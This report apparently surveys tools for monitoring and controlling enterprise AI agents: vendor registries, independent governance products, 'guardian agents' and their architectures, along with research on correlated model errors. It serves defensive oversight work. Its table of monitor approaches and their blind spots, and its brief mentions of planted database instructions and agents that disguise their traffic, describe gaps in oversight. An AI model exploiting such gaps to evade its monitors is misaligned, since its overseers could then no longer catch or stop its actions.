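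Salesforce also owns MuleSoft, whose Agent Fabric searches several clouds for agents and tool servers. Winks considers it more explicitly cross-cloud than the registries from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. But approval in one registry doesn't carry over to another unless someone connects them, so a company that uses all four may have to review the same agent four times.

OpenAI and Anthropic provide a narrower set of tools for business customers. OpenAI's enterprise plan includes an interface that lets a customer's archiving or security software collect records of employees' ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic introduced a similar interface for Claude in August 2025. Administrators of both products can control who has access and which outside services employees may connect. Claude Code can export records of its activity in OpenTelemetry's format, and a company can block it from running particular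 commands on employees' machines.

These logs are the best source for what an employee asked ChatGPT or Claude to do, but the company still needs its own database and server logs to confirm what happened next.

A coding agent on one laptop may now be subject to rules from several vendors. Intune can restrict it on the device, Greenlight can check its tool calls, and Anthropic can supply records of its activity. This gives a company more chances to catch a mistake, but each product has its own settings and records only part of the run. If the agent fails to finish a task, the engineer may have to check every product to find out which one blocked it.

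### The case for integration and the case against it

Charles Lamanna, a senior Microsoft executive, argued for integration when the company announced Agent 365. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft introduces Agent 365 control center* (2025) reports that he described the challenge as governing agents "without rebuilding the trusted systems they rely on". Most large companies already have accounts, access rules, device management and security staff. If agents fit into these, a company doesn't have to buy and learn a separate system.

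This argument has considerable merit. If both agents in the quarterly-report workflow ran on Microsoft's platform and used its mail service, the company could disable both credentials in one place and search their activity together. An outside monitoring tool would need access to each of those systems, and any of the connections could fail or miss something. Microsoft can also connect a supported platform without changes to the agents' code.

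However, the more a company puts into such a system, the harder it is to leave. Hinchcliffe distinguishes a connection, which lets another product reach a service, from portability, which lets a company take its policies, test results and records of past actions to a new system and keep operating. Many vendors offer connections. To check portability, Hinchcliffe suggests asking for a working test of the move to another system. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Infotech, pointed out to CBINEWS that AWS had not published any terms for exporting rules from Greenlight when it announced the preview.

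Lock-in is a particular problem for monitoring because old records remain useful after a company switches platforms. A lender may still need last year's traces as evidence when answering a complaint. If it can export only a spreadsheet of agents and their owners, it will not have that evidence.

Another concern is that vendors supervise their own agents. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told customers in November to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Microsoft sells both, as Hinchcliffe observes. The firm that supplies the agent also decides what counts as an error, how long to keep the records and which numbers appear on the dashboard. Agent 365 can filter agents by the hours of work they have assisted with, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in a high figure. A single fault in the platform could also disable both an agent's controls and its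 monitoring.

The vendors' records are not necessarily wrong, and companies have relied for years on security logs produced by their cloud providers. They usually reduce the risk by keeping copies elsewhere. It makes sense to do the same with agents' records, and to compare the vendor's figures with logs from systems the vendor doesn't run.

A company whose agents are mostly on one platform should probably start with that platform's tools, because they cover the most for the least work. It should put controls on irreversible actions in the systems where those actions take effect. For example, a mail server can hold every message from an agent to an outside address until someone approves it. This works whether the agent came from Microsoft, Amazon or an employee's own laptop, as long as the agent can send mail only through that server and from its own account.

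## What independent governance and monitoring tools offer

The cloud platforms' tools work best with the platforms' own agents, so a company that uses several platforms may prefer a vendor that doesn't run the agents it monitors. Holistic AI, one such vendor, quotes the research firm Gartner, which counted over 100 vendors that market AI governance capabilities but found that few products meet all the needs of a large company.

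Vendors use the word "governance" so loosely that it is more useful to ask what a tool would do for a particular workflow, such as the quarterly report.

### Inventory and compliance

IBM's watsonx.governance, Credo AI and OneTrust mainly serve people who have to show that a company follows the law and its own policies. These products keep an inventory of AI systems, assign owners, assess risks and collect evidence for auditors.

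Holistic AI's product builds its inventory by continuously scanning the company's cloud accounts and code. Each entry includes the system's owner, where it runs, what data it uses and which regulations apply. A scan might find the quarterly report's data agent and writing agent even if nobody had registered them, and link the data agent to the customer database.

A change of purpose is harder to detect. If managers start using the workflow to set sales bonuses, it becomes high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its code, databases and permissions may stay the same. The company still needs the workflow's owner to report new uses. Holistic AI says its inventory updates itself when a regulation or policy changes, but that doesn't help when only the managers' use of the output has changed.

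### Trace and quality monitoring

Fiddler, Arthur, Arize and Datadog sell tools for the engineers who keep AI systems working. Arize's product detects hallucinations (statements the model made up), measures output quality and traces how agents behave, according to MSSP Alert, a trade publication. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* notes that conventional software monitoring does not cover these problems.

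Suppose the data agent returns revenue growth of 8% and the writing agent's draft says 18%. Every call succeeded and took a normal amount of time, so conventional monitoring would find nothing wrong. A quality check could compare the draft with the figures in the trace and give the draft a low score. But if the data agent had used the wrong exchange rate and the writing agent had copied the resulting figure correctly, the draft would match the trace and pass. The company would catch that error only by comparing the figure with another source, such as the finance department's own total.

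The company should run the check before emailing the report and hold any draft with a low score, because a tool that scores only finished runs would score the report after it has gone out.

### Gateways and security tools

Independent vendors include Kong and TrueFoundry, which sell gateways, and Zenity, which sells security software for agents. An independent vendor's gateway can cover agents on several platforms. TrueFoundry's can also record which model answered each call. That record would help an engineer find out why this quarter's draft reads so differently from last quarter's.

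Some agents are hard to recognise from their traffic. Suppose a finance analyst uses a browser agent, which operates websites the way a person would, to copy figures from a customer's website into a report. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) reviewed the public documentation of 30 agents and found that only seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses for checking their traffic. Six identify themselves as the Chrome browser does and use home or local network addresses. A gateway would probably record such an agent as the analyst browsing the web. Security software on the analyst's laptop would have a better chance of detecting it.

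### Gartner's case for guardian agents

In February 2026, Gartner published its first guide to guardian agents, its name for AI systems that supervise other agents and help keep their actions within set goals and boundaries. The guide describes the market without rating products. Orchid Security, which sells identity software, described the guide in an article in The Hacker News. According to the article, guardian agents must make each agent's actions visible and traceable, continuously check that agents are secure and compliant, and enforce policies while agents run.

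Holistic AI is developing a product of this kind. Its Sentinel Agents monitor other AI systems for signs of risk, and its Operative Agents are meant to intervene when a system crosses a set threshold. For the quarterly report, the company might set a limit of 1,000 customer records per run. If the data agent began reading 40,000 records to calculate a single total, a Sentinel Agent could detect this and an Operative Agent could cut off the data agent's access. This would work only if the Sentinel Agent received the record count while the query was running, or if the data agent read the records in batches.

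Gartner argues that companies will need guardians independent of any one platform, because agents call tools and delegate tasks across several platforms. In the two-cloud version of the workflow, Microsoft's tools are best placed to follow the writing agent and Amazon's to follow the data agent. A guardian that received both sets of records could connect the customer data with the email and apply one rule to the whole run.

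Another argument for independence is that it avoids conflicts of interest. In *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, Neely (2026) points out that auditors are independent of the firms they audit and that banks don't let traders keep the only copy of the risk model.

Independence doesn't determine where the guardian should sit. Gartner describes six approaches, and Orchid Security adds its view of their weaknesses:

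| Approach | In the quarterly-report workflow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone oversight platform | Collects both agents' logs in one place | Often can't intervene |
| Gateway | Sits between the agents and their tools | Misses traffic that goes around it, and can become a bottleneck |
| Module inside an agent platform | Runs alongside the writing agent | Doesn't cover the data agent on another platform |
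| Extension of the orchestrator | Checks each handoff | Misses agents that the orchestrator doesn't direct |
| Split between local devices and the cloud | Checks some actions on the analyst's laptop | Is hard to set up well |
| Shared standards and interfaces | Connect the other tools | Are still immature |

Orchid Security sells a product in this market, but its criticisms are plausible, and the one about gateways matches what gateway vendors admit. The table also shows that independence and control can conflict. The module inside the platform can act fastest but covers only that platform. The standalone product covers both agents, though it may only be able to raise an alarm.

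Platform vendors have adopted the name too. In October, Microsoft announced its own Guardian Agents as part of Project Perception, a security system it had introduced in July. The system combines signals from accounts, data, networks and devices to estimate the risk of what an agent is trying to do, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* that, depending on the risk, the system can stop the agent from making changes, require a person to step in or shut the agent down.

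Neely objects that Microsoft "sells the watcher" and profits from the fear its warnings create, but he gives the warnings some weight because companies rarely criticise products they have invested billions in. He advises finding out who can stop each agent that handles sensitive data, and whether that person answers to the supplier or to the customer. This is a better test than the vendor's independence, because a company can buy an independent guardian and still depend on the platform to stop the agent.

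### What an outside supervisor misses and costs

A guardian outside the platform has only the information the agents and the systems around them supply. Microsoft argues that this is a problem even for its own tools. Lagonsin reports that, in Microsoft's view, security tools can already observe what agents do, but better oversight requires more insight into the models' reasoning. An independent vendor will usually have less access to that reasoning than the platform does.

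The missing information matters more for some decisions than for others. If the writing agent proposes an outside address, a guardian can check it against a list of approved recipients without knowing why the agent chose it. The reasoning would be more useful afterwards, when an engineer is working out whether the agent misread its instructions or followed an instruction planted in the database.

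Supervision also takes time and money. In the earlier example of a run with 20 model calls, the agent sends 420,000 tokens because it repeats the history with each call. A guardian that rereads the history at every step would roughly double the tokens the company pays to process. One that reviews only the final email would process 40,000 tokens, less than a tenth as many.

If each review takes three seconds, reviewing all 20 steps adds a minute to the run. That hardly matters for a quarterly report, but customers would not wait that long for a service assistant to answer.

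However, a guardian that reviews only the email would act too late to stop the data agent from reading 40,000 records. A sensible compromise is to use fixed limits, which take little computation, for database queries and a guardian for the few actions that need judgement. How well this works still depends on how often the guardian judges correctly. An independent vendor's guardian may also run on the same language model as the agent, since Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they reviewed use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

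Guardian agents were also still new in early 2026. Gartner wrote in February that most deployments were prototypes or pilots, although some advanced organisations were using early versions.

### Vendors that don't stay independent

A larger firm may later buy the independent vendor a company has chosen. Dynatrace (2026), which monitors conventional software, announced on 13 August that it had agreed to buy Arize, one such vendor. CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* gives the price as $915 million in cash and stock. By comparison, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast total spending on AI governance of $492 million for the year.

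Dynatrace plans to combine Arize's quality checks with its own data on applications, computing hardware and business processes. If the data agent returned incomplete figures for the quarterly report because a database was overloaded, an engineer could then find the bad output and its cause in the same product.

Frontier's November list of vendors includes three other startups that larger companies have bought: Lakera (by Check Point), CalypsoAI (by F5) and TruEra (by Snowflake). Gartner expects more consolidation, which may make startups financially safer but could also slow innovation and leave customers with products that no longer suit them.

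Some vendors whose governance tools cover many platforms also sell agents. Enterprise AI World's *Kore.ai Offers Agent Management Platform to Bring Governance and Control* describes a product that, according to Kore.ai, can manage agents from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce. Kore.ai also sells its own agent applications, so it has the same conflict of interest as Microsoft when a customer uses both.

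An acquisition creates this conflict only if the buyer sells agents, but any acquisition can change a product's price or end its support for a rival's platform. Customers should therefore make sure they can export their traces and test results, just as they should with a cloud platform.

### What the analysts compare

Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms came out in June 2026. A Magic Quadrant is a chart that places vendors by "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". OneTrust describes where the 13 vendors landed:

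| Group | Position on the chart | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | High on both | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |
| Challengers | High on execution | Holistic AI |
| Visionaries | High on vision | OneTrust, Airia, ModelOp, Credo AI, Monitaur |
| Niche Players | Lower on both | SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI, Saidot |

The chart is most useful to buyers of inventory and compliance products. It omits Fiddler, Arthur, Arize, Datadog, Kong, Zenity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so IBM's position as the top vendor doesn't show how its product compares with theirs.

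The chart also rates vendors as businesses, so the highest-placed vendor doesn't necessarily have the best product for a given job. A companion report scores the products on 13 capabilities and four kinds of use. Holistic AI says it received the highest score for risk and compliance, 3.90 out of 5, even though it isn't a Leader on the chart. It scored 3.81 for governing agents, which put it in the top three. These scores are analysts' judgements and don't measure the share of faults a product catches.

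Vendors use such reports as advertising. IBM emphasises that it is a Leader, Holistic AI says that it came first for one use, and OneTrust points out that it is Visionary. In *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026*, IBM offers the full report to anyone who fills in a form. Gartner states that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact.

The categories also overlap. In November, Gartner published a separate Magic Quadrant for AI agent management platforms. Livingston and Ashoori (2026) report in *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* that IBM is a Leader there as well. A company that wants to supervise its agents could reasonably consult either chart or the guide to guardian agents. In IBM's own June announcement, *IBM recognized as a Leader in the Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*, Ashoori and Byrd (2026) describe the governance category as "still taking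 shape".

Gartner also reported that, in a 2025 survey of 360 organisations, those with a governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. But organisations that take governance seriously are probably more likely to buy a platform, so the difference may have little to do with the product. The ratio also leaves out the underlying rates, which could be 17% against 5% or 85% against 25%, and the second result would be much more impressive.

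Frontier's report of 9 November is more careful about the kind of evidence it uses. It compares 23 products and lists 46 vendors and offerings in all, using the vendors' public documents. It separates controls that the documentation explains from announcements, previews and general claims. If a vendor hasn't publicly documented a function, the report leaves open whether the product has it. Frontier says the report is neither a ranking nor a certification.

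Frontier's most useful distinction, between listing agents and controlling them, also applies to Microsoft's registry. Frontier warns that vendors may put several functions on one screen without common rules or a working way to enforce them. Good documentation can show a buyer which agents a product can block, but not whether the block works when the mail server is busy or how often it stops a legitimate report.

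### Missing performance tests

Independent tests of commercial monitoring tools are hard to find. Neither Gartner's ratings nor Frontier's comparison measures how many faults a product catches, how many false alarms it raises or how much it slows an agent down. The vendor material cited here doesn't include an independent test either.

The closest work tests agents rather than the tools that monitor them. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* covers an audit that scores agents' security, and warns that the product a customer runs often has different security from the default version. The same would apply to a test of a monitoring tool, because a tool that catches a leak in a demonstration may miss it if the customer hasn't connected the mail server.

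A company can run its own test before buying a monitoring tool. It could copy the quarterly-report workflow, fill it with invented customers, and plant faults in some runs while leaving others clean. The faults might include an outside email address, a query that reads too many records, a figure that doesn't match the database, and a missing approval. For each run, the company should record whether the tool raised an alarm, identified the right step, and did so before the email was sent.

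Even a small test can rule out a bad product, such as one that catches only 10 of 20 planted faults. If a tool catches all 20, the company can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of similar faults. The main weakness is that real faults may not resemble the planted ones, so it helps if the faults are planted by people who didn't configure the tool. The clean runs matter just as much, because a tool that raised an alarm on every run would also catch all 20 faults.

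### What agents' makers disclose

An outside tool can only use the records that an agent makes available and the controls that it supports. The best public survey of these records and controls is the AI Agent Index, though it doesn't cover monitoring tools. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 widely used agents, of which 13 automate work for businesses, 12 are chat assistants and 5 operate web browsers. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information up to 31 December 2025, but didn't test how the agents behaved.

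Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues reviewed, ten provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Another six provide summaries of their reasoning but no detailed record of tool calls. For many of the business agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs. A company might therefore buy a good trace-monitoring product and find that its agent doesn't export the steps the product is meant to monitor.

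Twelve agents either have no usage monitoring or only notify users who have reached their usage limit. Such a notice could show that the data agent was stuck in a loop, but not that it had read the wrong records.

Stopping an agent may also be a problem. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others run autonomously without one, including the business products IBM watsonx, HubSpot Breeze and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw an agent from use. Stopping the writing agent there could also stop unrelated work, so an administrator might hesitate.

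The makers disclose even less about safety tests. For 25 of the 30 agents, they publish no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there is no public information about third-party testing. Business agents disclose the least about safety overall. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 69 of the business agents' 104 safety fields, or 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Only four agents in the index have safety documentation for the agent itself and not just its language model, and none of them is a business platform. Makers of business agents mostly present safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, names the firm that tested Breeze for security weaknesses but doesn't publish the method or results.

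These figures measure what makers disclose, which may be less than what they do. A business vendor may share test results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, and some of the products have probably changed since 2025. However, Staufer and colleagues gave the makers four weeks to check and correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

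Before paying for an outside tool that relies on reading an agent's traces and stopping individual runs, a company should ask the agent's maker for a sample trace and a demonstration of how to stop a single run.

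## Experiments on combining AI systems: errors passed on and errors shared

Independent tests of monitoring tools are rare, but researchers have run many controlled experiments on the systems these tools monitor. These experiments compare one agent with several, or one model's answer with a combined answer, on tasks with known solutions.

A combined system can fail in ways that a single one can't. In the quarterly-report workflow, the data agent might return the wrong revenue figure and the writing agent might repeat it. A record of what each agent received would reveal this. Or three models might check the draft for customers' names and all miss the same name. The record would then show that all three agreed, which looks reassuring. The company would have to compare the models' past mistakes to find out how far it can rely on their agreement.

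### Four ways to arrange agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing or checking them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and reviews the results, for up to five rounds.
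- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other messages.

The quarterly-report workflow is centralised. The researchers tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one of six benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the best, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the frontier. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. This makes the comparison fair, but each team member could do less work than the single agent. A company willing to pay for three agents, each with the full budget, might get better results.

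| Benchmark | Success with one agent | Best arrangement | Worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
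| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes in the table are relative to a single agent's success rate. On the finance tasks, a centralised team succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, which is an 80.8% improvement. On the planning tasks, independent agents succeeded only 17.0% of the time. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. The small differences in the table mean little, especially for the software and command-line benchmarks, where each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

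The traces suggest why the results vary so much. Finance tasks divide easily, since one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations. In the planning tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. The quarterly report falls between these cases, because agents can query two databases at once but can't draft the text until they have the figures.

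The most robust finding was that teams helped less when one agent already did well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse. This rule correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which presents the same experiments, calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That seems right, since decentralised teams did slightly better than one agent on the workplace tasks, where the single agent's success rate was already 62.9%. A company can apply the rule cheaply by running one agent on a sample of past tasks before it builds a team.

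Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's capability, the number of tools, the arrangement and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). The measures of coordination added very little, since a much simpler equation with only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents reached an R² of 0.360.

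The full equation was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting success rates, and identified the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations. It did worse with newer models. For three of them, tested on web browsing, it predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time.

### What error amplification measures

The study is often cited for its finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. These numbers are easy to misread because Kim, Gu and colleagues define trace-level error amplification as a measure of the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents. They estimate it from the tokens in the traces and set it at 1.0 for a single agent.

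The measure is not the final error rate. One agent failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be 918%. To compare final errors, the paper uses a separate ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply slightly lower values:

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
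|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Amplification presumably covers only the work that errors caused. It isn't the total amount of work, since independent agents took only 58% more turns than one agent.

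Amplification is also a poor guide to final results. Decentralised teams had more amplification than centralised ones but succeeded slightly more often. Amplification had no significant effect of its own in the equation (p = 0.658), but it had one in combination with the single agent's success rate. The researchers also used one value per arrangement for all six benchmarks, so the figures can't show which tasks are most affected.

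The paper makes the misreading easier by describing how "individual mistakes cascade to the final output". *SPD-RAG* (2026), which proposes a system for answering questions from many documents, repeats the figures as a reason for giving its agents a coordinator. A coordinator may well be a good idea there, but the better argument for one is that centralised agents succeeded 46.3% of the time and independent agents 37.0%.

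Orchestrators also seem to catch particular faults. Agents in centralised teams overlooked information they already had at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. The hybrid arrangement introduced new faults. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. Hybrid runs were also the longest, so a company that chose this arrangement would have to store and search the longest traces.

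### What gets lost at a handoff

The agents in those experiments mostly had access to the same information. Companies often separate information on purpose, as in the quarterly-report workflow, where the writing agent can't read the databases. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests this situation by splitting the information for a task among several agents and comparing them with one agent that has all of it. Teams of two lost 15–49% of the single agent's success rate. Teams of 50 lost 80–100% on the harder kinds of task. The agents mainly had difficulty combining the pieces into an answer.

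Keeping email away from customer records is still a good reason for the company to have two agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that teams are easiest to justify when their members really differ, for example in their permissions or owners. But the company should expect the separation to reduce accuracy. It could measure the loss by giving one agent all the information in a test environment with invented customers and no email.

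A final score also doesn't show which agents make errors worse. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate how each agent responds to errors in its input, then use these estimates to predict how errors spread through the workflow. Across three models and six workflows, the rank correlation between predicted and observed results was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that didn't consider agents individually.

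A company can try a simple version of this by changing the revenue growth that the data agent returns from 8% to 18% in 20 test runs and counting how often the writing agent questions the figure. If the writing agent never does, the company needs a check between the two agents. Such a test measures an agent's general tendency to question errors, but finding out which agent caused a particular failure is a separate problem.

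### Four ways to combine answers

When a system aggregates several answers to the same question, the final one gives an auditor little idea of what the alternatives were.

| Method | In the quarterly-report workflow | What the final result doesn't show | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Three models decide whether the draft names a customer | How close the vote was, and whether the voters were copies of one model | Each vote, the model version and the voting rule |
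| Picking one answer | Three models write drafts and a fourth chooses | Whether a rejected draft was better | Every draft and the chooser's scores |
| Merging | A model combines three drafts | Which draft each figure came from | Every draft and the source of each figure |
| Routing | One model gets the request | What the other models would have answered | The router's choice and scores, and the other models' answers for a sample of requests |

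Merging drafts from several models can produce an answer that none of the models gave. If two drafts say revenue grew 8% and one says 18%, a program that averages them will report 11.3%. A language model that merges the drafts might instead combine the 18% figure from one with the explanation for 8% growth from another. An auditor who compares either report with the database will find an error but won't know where it came from.

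A coordination method can also fail to choose a correct answer that one of the agents had already given. *DarkForest* (2026) measures how often this happens. A company can calculate the same figure only if it saves the answers the agents gave before communicating. After a debate, the agents may all give the same wrong answer, and a record of only those final answers would not show that they had ever disagreed.

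Some designs combine several of these methods. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) describe a system in which 44 agents plan an investment portfolio. 21 of them propose portfolios, criticise each other's proposals and vote by ranking them. A chief investment agent then combines the surviving proposals in seven ways and writes a memo that includes the dissenting views. If the result puts 5% of the money into an asset, every agent may have proposed 5%, or half may have proposed 10% and the rest nothing. The memo might explain which, but the company should also keep the original proposals, because the same agent combined them and wrote the memo.

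Many of the 21 proposals also rely on the same return forecasts from agents earlier in the process. If the forecast for US shares is too high, these proposals will all tend to include too many US shares, and a vote among them is unlikely to correct the error. The three founders of the company Altbridge designed the system and have run it to produce an example portfolio, which they stress is not a test of its performance.

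### The effective number of independent voters

Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the vote will be right only 80% of the time, so the company gains no accuracy by paying for the two extra models.

A formula for the effective number of independent voters shows where a group lies between these extremes. Suppose each of N models is right with probability p. Score each model 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so each score has a variance of p(1 − p). Let r be the average correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together.

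The variance of the total score is the sum of N variances of p(1 − p) and N(N − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of models that are right, a result that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also uses:

variance = p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

For M independent models, the variance would be p(1 − p) ÷ M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives:

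M = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

If r is 0.68, ten models count as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent voters. As N grows, M approaches 1 ÷ r, so adding more models soon makes almost no difference:

| Correlation (r) | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. They also let copies of one model bet on the answers to questions. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right 66.0–69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

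The researchers attribute much of the similarity to a training stage that teaches models to give the answers people prefer. In one model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. However, most of the models were small, and the questions concerned common misconceptions, which may make errors more alike than they would be in ordinary office work.

The formula describes how much the share of correct systems varies, not the accuracy of a vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates that accuracy using a statistical model in which each AI system's answer depends on a hidden score. If each system is right 80% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.68, even a vote among an unlimited number of systems would be wrong about 15% of the time.

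Shared errors are even more harmful when a single objection can stop the process. Suppose each of the three models that check the quarterly report misses 10% of leaks. All three will miss only 0.1% of leaks if their errors are independent, but 10%, a hundred times as many, if their errors are identical.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provided the first large body of evidence of shared errors, from more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. That baseline is rather low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. Still, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different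 companies. The models are old now, but this pattern gives little reason to hope that better models make more varied mistakes.

The study also found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. If a company uses one language model to grade another, mistakes the two share could therefore inflate the scores.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair. By the formula, the three models would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

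The correlation between the models' errors probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters independently choose random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the events happen. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Models can therefore have highly correlated errors without sharing any biases. More direct evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

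In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that the models collectively have the right answers but that shared errors prevent a vote from selecting them.

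The 98.4% is weak evidence of knowledge. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Shared errors also only partly explain why the vote lost to the best model. The weakest model was right 57.7% of the time, but its vote counted as much as Gemini's.

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten percentage points better than the average model. Voting would therefore help a company that didn't know which model was best, though a company with 305 questions and reliable answers to them could find the best model by testing each one.

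A panel of models with more similar abilities also did little better than its best member, and sometimes worse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

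Kohli's most useful result for auditors is that when all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Statistical methods such as weighting the models by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. People disagree on many of the items, so the panel might do better on clear-cut questions. Even so, a unanimous vote does not justify skipping a human check on an irreversible action.

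Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found an even higher correlation, 0.96, in daily advice on 24 US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9% if they had been independent. When all three gave an opinion on a stock, they nearly always said to buy it, so they were usually right or wrong together. This was one person's record over nine months, and accuracy might differ in another period. But it does show that a company can query models from three suppliers separately and get almost no disagreement.

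### Routing and its upper limit

A router avoids the problem of weak models outvoting strong ones, because it asks only one model. To gain accuracy, it has to predict which model will be right before seeing any answers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores from a benchmark of routers:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model at random | 48.8 |
| Always using the best single model | 68.0 |
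| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
| Best model for each question, chosen with hindsight | 91.6 |

The best router scored about four points higher than the best single model, close to the score from using the best model for each dataset. A company might get most of that gain with a simple rule, such as sending legal questions to one model and coding questions to another. Some of the remaining gap of nearly 20 points is probably luck, as in the Colombian-law test. When many models answer a question, one may be right by chance, and no router could learn to predict that.

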